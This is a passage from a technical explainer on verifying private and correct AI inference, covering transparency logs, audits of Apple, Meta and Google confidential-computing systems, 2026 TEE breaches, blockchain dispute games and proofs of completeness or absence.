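The operator sends $h_{1-4}$, $h_{5-6}$ and $h_{7-8}$. The verifier calculates $R_6$ from the first two and compares it with the root it saved earlier. It then calculates $R_8$ from all three and compares it with the new signed root. If the operator had deleted or altered the third entry, $h_{1-4}$ would have changed, so at least one of the roots would not match. The verifier does not have to download any entries, and the proof for a log with a million entries contains only about 20 hashes.

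An inclusion proof does not expire. If a release from last year has a serious security flaw, its hash stays in the log, and a client that checks only for inclusion will still accept it. The client therefore also needs a maximum age for releases or a list of withdrawn ones.

### Different logs for different people

Neither proof can reveal that an operator is keeping two logs. Suppose the logs are identical except that the second also lists a spying version of the software. The operator shows the second log only to one journalist's phone and the first to everyone else. The phone gets a valid inclusion proof for the spying version, and each log passes every consistency check against its own past. Researchers who examine the first log find nothing wrong. To discover this "split view", someone would have to compare the journalist's root with another person's.

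Witnesses can make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after it has checked a consistency proof between the two. Clients then reject any root that lacks the signatures of at least $k$ out of $n$ witnesses. An honest witness who has signed a root from one log will not sign a conflicting root from the other. For both logs to collect $k$ signatures, the number of dishonest witnesses must therefore be at least

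$$2k - n$$

If clients require signatures from three of the five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to make a split view possible. Requiring four signatures raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three, but two offline witnesses could then stop a new release, including an urgent security fix, from reaching anyone.

### What a log does not check

Outsiders can use hashes to check that the history in a transparency log or a blockchain has not been altered. A blockchain's full nodes also recompute every result, whereas a log's operator and witnesses check only that new entries were added without changing or removing earlier ones. Those checks would not exclude a release that gives wrong answers or loads a smaller model. The log records which code the provider has permitted, and the attestation shows that a machine started with permitted code, but no one recomputes the service's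 answers.

This makes a log much cheaper to run. It also needs no consensus, because two software releases can't conflict the way two payments of the same coin can. A single operator can therefore put them in any order, but that operator can also refuse an entry or shut the log down.

A smart contract's upgrade history is a closer comparison because, like the log, it shows when the code changed. A provider could copy Arbitrum One's upgrade delay by logging each release ten days before using it, so that reviewers could read it first.

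### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI tasks too large for an iPhone or a Mac. At first, it ran only on servers that Apple had built with its own chips. The device encrypts each request for particular servers only after checking that their attested software matches a release in Apple's public log. The load balancers that distribute the requests cannot decrypt them.

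Apple also left out the remote command line and general-purpose logging that administrators normally depend on, so only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the servers. Each server generates new encryption keys for its data disk whenever it restarts and does not keep the old ones, so nobody can read what was on the disk before.

An attacker who can't publish a version of the software that spies on users without being noticed might instead break into one server and steer a chosen person's requests to it. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request. An outside company relays the request to conceal the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The device also encrypts the request for only some of the servers. If an attacker controlled one of 1,000 servers and each device encrypted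 its request for ten of them, the attacker could read at most about 1% of requests and could not choose whose.

Apple relies on a controlled supply chain to make physical attacks on the servers difficult. Its staff take high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server with a tamper switch, and they inspect it again at the data center while an outside observer watches.

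Outsiders can inspect more of PCC than of most services. Apple promised to publish every production version of the software, including the operating system and the applications. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use the company's tools to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the programs, and run a release in a virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious security flaws.

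But Apple publishes only part of the source. The published parts include the code that validates attestations, the code that enforces the log on users' devices, and a filter that keeps private data out of the server's reports. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, unless a related software update comes out sooner. A device might therefore send prompts for weeks to software that nobody outside Apple has been able to examine. If Apple later published a different program, though, it wouldn't match the log entry.

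In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. Apple says outsiders should also be able to examine the firmware and the host's operating system, whereas many confidential computing systems simply treat the host as untrusted.

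Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must also rely on at least two roots of trust, such as security chips, from independent vendors. If the check against the ledger works, someone who extracts a key from an Intel server outside Google's data centers should therefore not be able to pass that server off as part of the system. An attacker inside the data centers is harder to exclude. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the compiled software and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode.

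### Two reviews of Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing to provide AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, without letting Meta read the messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the features will be optional and that people can keep their most sensitive chats out of them. According to CyberInsider, the messages go to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, connected to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The company Fastly relays the requests to hide who sent them, and another company, Cloudflare, manages the transparency logs.

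Meta hired the security firm NCC Group to review the message summaries in January 2025. NCC's consultants spent 115 person-days and made 21 findings. According to CyberInsider, Meta fixed 16 of them, accepted the risk of four, and had yet to fix one low-risk problem.

Three of the problems that Meta fixed show that a system with a log can still fail its users. The protected machines started unnecessary network connections, which might have provided a hidden way to get data out. A missing check on the age of log entries could have let an attacker run an outdated, vulnerable version indefinitely. WhatsApp received some encryption keys directly from Meta, so Meta could in theory have given selected users different keys from everyone else. This resembles a split view, except that the provider would single out users with a different key instead of a different log.

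A second firm, Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks on Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings as of August 2025. The firm rated eight of them as high in severity, four as medium, four as low, and 12 as informational. The eight serious ones affect almost every step between the source code and the client:

| High-severity finding | What such a weakness can allow |
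|---|---|
| No guarantee that an attestation is fresh | Reusing an attestation from before a change |
| No check of the reported firmware version against the chip's certificate | Passing off old firmware as current |
| Attestation not tied to Meta's own machines | Using an AMD server that somebody else controls |
| Host can insert environment variables | Changing what the software does through its settings |
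| Host can insert hardware description tables | Running the host's instructions inside the protected machine |
| Software images not reproducible | Hiding code that is missing from the source |
| Separate sections of the log not enforced | Presenting an entry as something it is not |
| No verification of NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Sending messages to an unprotected GPU |

The problem with the images makes the other problems harder to find, because outside reviewers can't confirm that the source code they read matches the software on the servers. The last problem is easy to overlook from outside, because a phone could correctly verify the processor's attestation without detecting it.

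Some of the less serious findings also concern the log. The check of certain unpublished files against the log could fail without warning, and log entries never expired. Trail of Bits also noted that the log relied on one central party to be honest, a weakness that witnesses are meant to reduce.

These findings describe the system at the time of the review, and a team with 12 weeks and access to the developers will usually find more than an outsider could. So the 28 findings aren't evidence that Meta's system is worse than one nobody has reviewed. But eight serious flaws are hard to reconcile with the idea that users could already verify Meta's promise themselves.

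NCC's more lasting concern was that Meta had not made all of its software public, that it controls its own signing keys, and that the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA is secret. A user who doesn't want to trust Meta therefore has to trust two auditors Meta hired, as well as AMD and NVIDIA.

### The review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute similarly gives phones access to larger models in the cloud and is meant to keep the user's data as private as if the phone had done the work. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. They examined the overall design in April and May and selected components from June to September.

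NCC reviewed selected components along most of the path of a request, including the encryption and attestation between the front-end servers and the part that runs the model, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and the front-end server's source code. It also assessed the cryptography of the T-Log logging system and the settings that control which outside calls the protected software may make. NCC worked remotely and did not inspect the machines. The review covers the system as it was in 2025, and a later release could change any of these components.

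Apple's approach gives independent researchers the most freedom, because they can choose what to examine without asking permission and can check again after every update. A hired firm stops when its contract ends, but it sees source code that the public may not. Ideally, a service would have both kinds of review.

### Two breaches in November 2026

Some smaller companies sell private inference as their main product, running models in TEEs so that even the provider can't read the prompts. In November 2026 two of them, Phala and NEAR AI, reported break-ins. In both cases, the attackers bypassed the protected hardware without defeating it.

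ENTER.CO reports that Phala told customers an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model. Phala dated the intrusion to October 21 and 22 but thought it might have lasted until November 8. According to Miller, the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers work without the usual protection. The attacker also needed access to a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

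Reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed after the canary study, but both Miller and ENTER.CO include Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after November 11. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE should have prevented the leak. This seems right, but it makes the client responsible. If the client or the router sends prompts without first requiring a valid attestation, the provider can turn off the protection without anyone noticing.

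NEAR AI did have the protection on, but its servers ran models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program, and an attacker exploited a flaw in it to run code inside a protected machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) reports that on November 8 the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From that server, the attacker reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The attacker also got the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents, but these had been running outside the TEE.

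A TEE does not protect against flaws in the program inside it, which has to decrypt the prompt to answer it. NEAR AI's software had such a flaw, but the attestation would still have been genuine because the server had started with exactly the software that NEAR AI had published. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

### What volunteer reviewers saw and missed

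NEAR AI's source code and settings were public, so outsiders had a fair chance to find the weakness first. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, nearly did. It had reviewed every software image since July. In August its reviewers noted that some of SGLang's administrative functions required no password. In September they added that only NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, stood between those functions and the outside world.

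The teemoon reviewers treated the open functions behind the proxy as a minor problem. They did not notice that one of the functions could run code, or that a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through. The attacker used both the function and the flaw.

Phala also had some warning, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's customer traffic went through software left in bypass mode.

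In another case, volunteers reviewed the same code four times between March and November 2026 without noticing a flaw, which the researcher KTibow reported that November. Venice, a company that resells private inference, encrypts the customer's prompt so that only the protected machine can read it. The machine encrypts its answer with a key sent alongside the prompt, but this key is not covered by the prompt's encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it for every request. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its server, could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. Miller, who describes all of these cases, wrote one of the four reviews.

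Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of dstack, a component used in both NEAR AI's and Phala's systems. Miller also knows of no provider of this kind that offers rewards for reporting flaws in it, whereas Apple has a million-dollar reward for reported flaws. Published code supports a privacy claim only if skilled people have a reason to read the release that is currently running. Reviewers also have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

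### Plans at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere

The larger AI companies are interested in private inference partly because business customers have begun to worry about what data the companies keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) says that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton have reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its retention policy.

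Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) presents a design for private inference, including its principles and security risks. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, says the design aims to protect users' data and keep the model's weights secure. The second aim gives Anthropic its own reason to adopt such a system, whatever its customers ask for. Anthropic has also opened a test version of a separate product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors for misuse while companies keep their own data.

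OpenAI is testing Private Inference, a service that uses confidential computing, with a small group of companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test on November 25, 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that the company has not disclosed the technical design, the price or the names of the test customers. Because the design is undisclosed, outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI will publish its software or keep a public log.

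A provider that can't read prompts can't search them for misuse. To address this, OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September. Axios reports that automated checks look for patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers can keep the data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If OpenAI published and logged the checking software, outsiders could see what triggers the signal and how much information it contains.

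On September 16, 2026, Cohere added a confidential mode to Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a separate copy of Cohere's models. The mode uses Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and at launch it cost no more than the standard version. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a service run by Intel checks the attestation, so customers who accept the result rely on Intel even if the processor comes from AMD.

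A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts, which matters if a machine runs for weeks. Cohere plans to make all of its serving software open source, which would let outsiders look for code that stores or exports data. Until then, they can check that the software matches a hash Cohere has approved, but they can't read the code to see what it does.

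### How much this says about the model

These systems mainly support the claim that nobody kept or read the prompt. They can also help support the claim that nobody used the data for another purpose, because software that can't send a prompt out can't pass it to another firm. Their designers were not primarily trying to show which model wrote an answer.

A log can contain the hash of a model's weights as well as the hash of a program. Outsiders would then see when the provider changed the model, even if the weights were secret. If everyone sees the same log, and it permits only one set of weights under the name "Model M", it can link an evaluator's tests to the model that customers use, much as the hash in IMMACULATE does. If the log permits both a large model and a small one under that name, the attestation also has to identify which one produced the answer.

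Apple comes fairly close to this. It protects the model's files on its servers the same way it protects the software, so someone who broke into a server could not simply replace them. This supports the claim that the server runs a model Apple approved. But users cannot independently check how good that model is or whether a weaker one has replaced it, and Apple's list of what it publishes covers executable software, not model weights.

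The clearest evidence of which model ran for Meta's summaries comes from NCC's auditors. They confirmed that the system used Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, along with a separate internal model that filters content. Outsiders have to trust NCC on this, and the finding applies only to the period of the audit.

Providers of open-weight models could let outsiders verify more, because anyone can hash the published weights and compare the result with an attested hash. Public settings can also show the precision of the weights. Miller links to a NEAR AI configuration file whose name indicates that the company runs GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights.

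The NEAR AI breach also shows a limit of this evidence. NEAR AI's report describes an attacker who could read requests, but anyone who can run code inside the protected machine might also be able to change the weights in its memory. If they did, the attestation would still match the public record even though a different model was producing the responses.

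## What a blockchain adds to an AI service

Some companies advertise their AI as verifiable because they use a blockchain. The model still runs on ordinary servers, because an Ethereum contract would take years to generate one long answer. The blockchain therefore only holds records and money and runs small checks.

| Use of the ledger | What the ledger establishes | What stays off it |
|---|---|---|
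| Timestamping a commitment | Someone had this data by a certain time | How the data came about |
| Paying for work | Who paid whom, how much and when | Whether anyone did the work properly |
| Holding a deposit | The provider has money to lose | The evidence that it cheated |
| Checking a proof or attestation | The proof or signature passed the contract's check | The computation, and which model the commitment stands for |

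### Timestamps

Suppose the provider of Model M records the hash of an answer in an Ethereum contract, and the transaction enters a block at noon. If the provider later reveals the answer, anyone can confirm that it existed by noon. But the hash would also match if a smaller model or a person had written the answer. Adding the hash of Model M's weights to the record doesn't prove that Model M wrote the answer, because the provider can attach that hash to any text.

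A timestamp can also make a model look better than it is. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. A company can put all 1,024 into a Merkle tree, record the root on a blockchain, and later reveal only the correct set. The record would correctly show that the company had a perfect forecast in advance. To rule out this trick, someone would have to see every entry under the root or receive the forecast before the events.

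Timestamps are still useful for audits in which the provider must commit to its answers before it knows which ones an auditor will examine. One Merkle root can cover a million answers from a single day, and everyone who reads the chain sees the same root. A transparency log with enough honest witnesses gives the same assurance.

### Payments and deposits

A contract can hold a customer's payment and release it when some condition is met. In Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, the condition is that nobody objects in time. The provider runs the model and posts

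$$C_0 = H(r_w \,\|\, r_g \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, \text{meta})$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_g$ are Merkle roots of the weights and of the model's structure, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. The last item includes the type of chip, the software versions and the length of the challenge period. If the period ends without a challenge, the contract pays the provider. The ledger then records that nobody objected, which could mean that the answer was right or that nobody checked it.

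Other networks pay for quality, using small models to score the answers. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, which proposes a competing design, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights to score well with such a scoring model. It scored 0.89, close to the 0.91 for a genuine model with 70 billion weights, but human raters gave it 0.52 and the larger model 0.88. A network that relied on these scores would pay the full price for bad answers from a cheap model.

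A deposit gives the provider something to lose. Everyone can see how large it is, and the contract can prevent the provider from withdrawing it early. But one deposit often has to cover many answers. Suppose a provider deposits $10,000 and serves a million answers a day, each open to challenge for seven days. If substituting a cheaper model saves one cent per answer, the provider can save $70,000 on the 7 million answers pending at any time. The contract must therefore also withhold payment for bad answers, or limit how many answers one deposit can cover.

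### A dispute game, step by step

Before a contract can take someone's deposit, it needs evidence that it can process. A dispute game produces this evidence by narrowing a disagreement about a huge computation to one small operation. Arbitrum One does this for ordinary programs, and Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, adapted the method to language models:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights and the program.
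2. The provider answers a prompt and posts the result with a deposit.
3. A challenger runs the same model on the same prompt. If the result differs, the challenger puts up a deposit and opens a dispute.
4. Each side has a list of states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$, which are snapshots of the computer's memory after each step. The two sides agree on $S_0$, which contains the prompt and the weights, but disagree on $S_n$.
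5. The challenger posts the Merkle root of the state halfway through. If the provider agrees with it, the dispute moves to the second half of the computation. If not, it moves to the first half.
6. They keep halving until they agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it.
7. The contract receives the parts of the memory that this step uses, with Merkle proofs. It runs the step, computes the new root and penalizes the side whose root was wrong.

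In a computation of eight steps, for example, the challenger posts $S_4$ and the provider agrees, so the dispute is about steps 5 to 8. The challenger then posts $S_6$ and the provider disagrees, which leaves steps 5 and 6. Finally, the challenger posts $S_5$ and the provider agrees, so after three rounds the contract only has to run step 6.

For a computation of one billion steps, the number of rounds is

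$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30$$

because $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion. If each side took an hour for each move, 30 rounds would take 60 hours. Yao and colleagues split the computation into more than two parts per round. With 32 parts, six rounds would be enough, since $32^6 = 2^{30}$, but the provider would have to post more hashes in each round.

A large model doesn't fit into the simple computer that the contract imitates. Conway and colleagues' version has at most 4 gigabytes of memory, while the 7-billion-weight Llama model they used needs about 26. The two sides therefore search for their disagreement in two stages. They first find the large operation they disagree on, such as a matrix product, and can use GPUs to do so. Then they search the elementary instructions within that operation. If the billion steps consist of 1,000 operations with a million instructions each, the stages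 take 10 and 20 rounds. The total is still 30, but each side has to simulate only a million instructions slowly instead of a billion. Moving from the first stage to the second requires a zero-knowledge proof that the second search starts from the right state.

### Who will check

The game needs at least one honest challenger, who must have the weights, the prompt and enough hardware to run the model. Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have about as much computing power as the provider. They designed their system for open models, because outsiders cannot challenge an answer from a model whose weights are secret.

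If each of $m$ checkers is dishonest with probability $p$, Conway and colleagues put the chance that at least one is honest at $1 - p^m$. With ten checkers and $p = 0.5$, that chance is 99.9%. The formula assumes that the checkers are independent, so it would be far too optimistic if one company secretly controlled all ten.

Even an honest checker may not bother to check. Suppose checking an answer costs $C$, catching a false one earns a reward $R$, and each checker loses $L$ if a false answer stands. If the provider cheats with probability $p_c$, checking is worthwhile on average only if

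$$p_c > \frac{C}{R + L}$$

If checking an answer costs a tenth of a cent and $R + L$ is one dollar, a provider can falsify just under one answer in 1,000 without giving anyone a financial reason to check them. This is called the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues propose testing whether the checkers are working. The provider first posts only a hash of its answer. Each checker hashes the answer together with their own address and must respond if the result is below a set threshold. Checkers who haven't run the model can't tell when a response is due, and they pay a penalty for failing to give one. For an answer that costs $0.001 to compute, the researchers suggest requiring a response from a checker 0.1% of the time, with a penalty of about $1. They estimate the extra cost at $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the answer. The scheme doesn't stop checkers from sharing one computed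 answer among themselves.

*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper about a different network, reports that the ORA Protocol's blockchain AI service has processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This is weak evidence unless someone reran those requests, because a false answer that nobody checks looks the same as a correct one.

### Arithmetic, data and time

Chips can round differently, so two honest parties can get different results, and one of them would lose a deposit. Conway and colleagues avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic and software that rounds identically on every machine, which makes the results somewhat less accurate.

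*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a customer gives the same job to at least two providers. The customer gets the right result if one of them is honest, but accepts a wrong result if all of them are dishonest. A referee with little computing power settles disputes by rerunning one operation. The system's software forces every chip to add numbers in the same order, which increased running time on an A100 by 58% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and by 98% for one with 8 billion. The software works only at 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues have not yet built the referee as an Ethereum contract, partly because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

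Yao and colleagues let results differ within limits. For each operation, they calculate the largest error that rounding could cause, which sets a loose limit. They also set a tighter limit from errors measured on four types of GPU, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Once a dispute has narrowed to one operation, a simple calculation can check the result against the looser limit, but checking it against the tighter one takes a committee vote. Attacks designed to stay within the looser limit succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3 8B, and none got past the tighter limit. The stronger protection depends on most of the committee being honest, because the contract acts on the committee's vote instead of running the operation itself.

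Because challengers need to see the prompt, dispute games are a poor fit for confidential work, unless the customer is the challenger.

Finally, the game takes time. Customers can read an answer immediately, but it isn't final until the challenge period ends, typically after seven days according to Chan and colleagues. Dishonest challengers can delay even a correct answer by disputing it one after another. Nine challengers taking 60 hours each could delay it for more than 22 days, although each would lose a deposit. Such a delay hardly matters in a chat, but it would be a serious problem for a contract that approves loans based on the answer.

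### Proofs in contracts, and two standards

A contract can also check a cryptographic proof of an answer, as in a validity rollup, with no challenger or waiting period. The proof must be small because Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for almost every byte. A 19-megabyte FlashProve proof would need about 300 million gas, or five full blocks, before the contract had checked anything. Developers would have to use a different proof system or wrap the large proof in a second, much shorter one.

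*ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025), a proposed standard for Ethereum contracts, sets out a common format for such checks. A registry gives each model a number and stores hashes of its weights, its structure and the key for checking its proofs. Another contract takes the model's number, the output, a proof and a commitment to the input. It cancels the transaction if anything fails to match, and otherwise records that it verified the result.

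Much depends on whoever sets up these contracts. The model's owner can replace the stored hashes, so Aryaethn advises users to pin the exact hashes they expect. The sample code also contains a placeholder that accepts every proof. If a developer forgot to replace it, the contract would still follow the format but would report every answer as verified.

Ethereum's website lists ERC-7992 as a draft. It does not seem to have become the common format yet, since a later proposal, *Universal AI Inference Verification Registry*, says developers still have to write a separate adapter for each type of proof.

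*ERC-7007* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a standard for tokens for AI-generated content, such as pictures. Ethereum's website does not label it a draft. Each token has a number derived from the hash of the prompt, and the contract has a function called "verify". For a model with cryptographic proofs, this function checks the proof. For a model with a dispute game, the proof field can be empty and the function checks only that the challenge period has ended and that the content is up to date, so content can count as verified because nobody objected.

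The standard allows only one token per prompt, which is meant to keep each work unique. But adding a space to the prompt changes its hash, so the same picture could probably get a second token. The project that issues the tokens also chooses how to commit to the model, so buyers need to find out which weights that commitment covers.

7007 Protocol's *Overview* claims that ERC-7007 and dispute-game proofs provide a "trustless framework" for issuing AI content, verifying copyright and making money from it. 7007 Labs' *erc 7007* adds that this secures the content's provenance and makes the use of models transparent. The ledger establishes who holds a token and when they got it, but the provenance claim depends on the dispute game, and therefore on someone having rerun the model. No smart contract on Ethereum can settle copyright, because it is a legal question.

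### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Chan and colleagues, of the company DGrid AI, combine hardware, disputes and proofs to avoid the long wait. The model runs in a TEE, which signs hashes of the prompt and the answer. The customer can accept the answer after about half a second, once the signature is verified. Anyone can still dispute the answer during the challenge period. The contract also selects some answers at random, for which the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof. A provider caught cheating loses its deposit.

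With a 1% rate of random checks, the researchers claim an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of $0.07 per query. These figures come from simulations and hardware models, and they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which puts the cost of checking one proof at $45 and the time to produce one at more than 1,200 seconds. If 1% of queries needed a proof, the average query would cost at least $0.45 and take at least 12 seconds.

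The paper's algorithm could reduce the overhead of proofs, because it selects 1% of batches and checks one answer from each. With 100 answers per batch, the proofs would add less than half a cent and 0.12 seconds to the average query, but each answer would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. The signature's stated cost is also doubtful. Chan and colleagues price a proof that uses 350,000 gas at $45 and a signature that uses 40,000 gas at $0.02, but at the same gas price the signature would cost about $5.

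The design has two further gaps. First, the signed statement covers the program in the TEE but not the model's weights. Second, challengers need the prompt to rerun the model, but the customer encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it. Unless the customer shares the prompt, nobody else can challenge the answer. If someone extracted the TEE's signing key and used it to sign a false answer, a customer who had kept the prompt private would have to notice the error and rerun the model alone.

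The researchers suggest basing the rate of random checks on the amount at stake, with no checks for a one-cent query and a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. This seems sensible, but the trade would then need an ordinary cryptographic proof, with the cost and delay that the TEE was supposed to avoid.

### Whether the ledger is worth having

The best argument for these designs is that no single operator can rewrite the records or refuse to pay, so a provider can't delete a commitment it regrets. If a challenger wins a dispute, the contract automatically takes the provider's deposit, even if the provider is anonymous or in a country where the customer couldn't sue. Yao and colleagues used Ethereum because it already offers reliable records, deadlines and deposits.

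A blockchain can help with enforcement, which matters because proof that a provider cheated is not much use to a customer who can't get any money back. The main objection to using one is that it isn't needed for evidence of correctness, and that is true. The evidence still comes from rerunning the model, a cryptographic proof or a TEE, all of which work without a blockchain. A customer can check a FlashProve proof at home, and Yao and colleagues write that a trusted central coordinator could run their protocol.

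With automatic penalties, a bug in the contract could make an honest provider lose its deposit. Giving someone the power to repair the contract carries the same risk as upgrade powers on rollups.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found that only three maintained public code repositories on GitHub. Customers of the other 17 can inspect the contracts on the chain but may be unable to read the software that runs the model.

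A blockchain therefore makes the most sense for a market in which strangers rent out their GPUs to run open models. Anyone can rerun the work to check it, and a deposit may be the only thing a dishonest provider has to lose. An established company with a secret model gains less, because it can publish its commitments in an ordinary log and accept penalties in an ordinary contract. Even with a blockchain, outsiders would need a proof, a TEE or access to the weights to find out whether the company had cheated.

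## Claims about totals, absence and training

A system like FlashProve proves that a specific model generated one reply. Suppose the provider of Model M answers a million prompts a day and publishes valid cryptographic proofs for 10,000 of the answers. A cheaper model could have written the other 990,000, because the provider chose which answers to prove. Even a proof for every answer would not show that the provider deleted the prompts, or that nobody is training a secret model in the same building.

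A random audit helps because the verifier chooses which answers to check. But the verifier chooses from a list, and can't select an answer that the provider left off it.

Arms-control inspectors treat the correctness and the completeness of a declaration as separate problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks countries' declarations about their nuclear material for both. Proofs, reruns and attestations can show that a declared computation is correct, but showing that the declaration is complete takes other evidence.

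### What each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that could support it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Model M gave this answer | A proof, a rerun or an attestation | The commitment stands for the real Model M |
| Completeness | These are all the answers served today | A published list, checked by customers with receipts | Someone holds a receipt for each missing answer and checks it |
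| Absence | Nobody kept this prompt | Attested software that cannot save or send it | The data has no other way out of the machine |
| Quantity | The company used at most 10 million chip-hours | An inventory of chips, with meters | The company has no unlisted chips |

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

Receipts work as follows. The provider signs a receipt for every answer and publishes the Merkle root of the day's list. A customer whose answer is missing can show the receipt to anyone. If the provider omits $m$ answers and each affected customer checks with probability $c$, the chance that nobody notices is

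$$(1 - c)^m$$

If 1% of customers check their receipts, 500 omissions by the provider have a 0.7% chance of all going undetected. But when a company's own staff use a model, no outsider has a receipt to check.

### What a complete ledger leaves out

A blockchain avoids this problem for its own records, because a payment counts only if it is in the ledger. Full nodes apply every transaction in the chain and no others, so the state root covers every account.

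A sorted Merkle tree can prove that an item is missing from a list. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a list contains the hash 7f3a. The prover shows that 7e10 is at position 412 and 81c4 is at position 413. If the list is in order, nothing can lie between those two entries, so the list does not contain 7f3a. Ethereum allows similar proofs because it arranges its accounts by the hashes of their addresses. Such a proof shows only that an item is missing from the ledger, and the item may still exist elsewhere.

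An exchange that holds coins for its customers might sign a message with the keys to its addresses to prove that it controls them. Everyone can see on the ledger, which is complete and correct, that these addresses contain 100,000 coins. But if the exchange's private database shows that it owes its customers 130,000 coins, it is 30,000 short. It may also have borrowed some of the 100,000 coins for the day of the demonstration.

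The exchange could publish its debts in a Merkle tree that adds up the balances on the way to the root. Each customer would get a proof that the total includes their balance. This is the receipt method again, and it often fails to reveal that a few large debts are missing. If the exchange leaves out its 20 largest customers and each has a 1% chance of checking, there is an 82% chance that nobody notices. A bank loan would not appear in a tree of customer balances. The published total is therefore a minimum for what the exchange owes.

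### Proving that something did not happen

Copying a prompt does not change the original, so an inspector who examines one server cannot rule out that another server holds a copy. An inspector who watches the provider wipe a disk learns only that this disk no longer contains the prompt.

Restricting the machine before the prompt arrives provides better evidence. If the attested software can't store the prompt or send it anywhere except back to the customer, the absence claim becomes a set of positive claims about the software and the machine. Apple's Private Cloud Compute takes this approach. The evidence still fails if an attacker runs other code inside the protected machine, as happened at NEAR AI.

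Evidence that nobody trained a larger model is easier to find, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs took place. If verified work accounts for nearly all of a company's chip-hours, too few remain for another large run. This requires both an account of all the company's computing and a way to verify training runs.

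### Re-running parts of a training run

Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them many times, each time using another batch of data. If $W_t$ is the set of weights after $t$ steps and $D_t$ is the next batch, then

$$W_{t+1} = \text{step}(W_t, D_t)$$

This has the same form as a blockchain's state transition. Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training.

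*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines the task as showing that a model's final weights came from training on a stated dataset. The developer provides a training transcript containing the data in order, the training procedure and the checkpoints. A verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, but this would take as much computation as the original training.

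*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a cheaper check:

1. The verifier uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights are random. Otherwise, the developer could have trained on private data first.
2. The verifier selects some of the checkpoints.
3. It loads each selected checkpoint and trains on the recorded data until the next one.
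4. It rejects the transcript if the resulting weights differ too much from the recorded ones.

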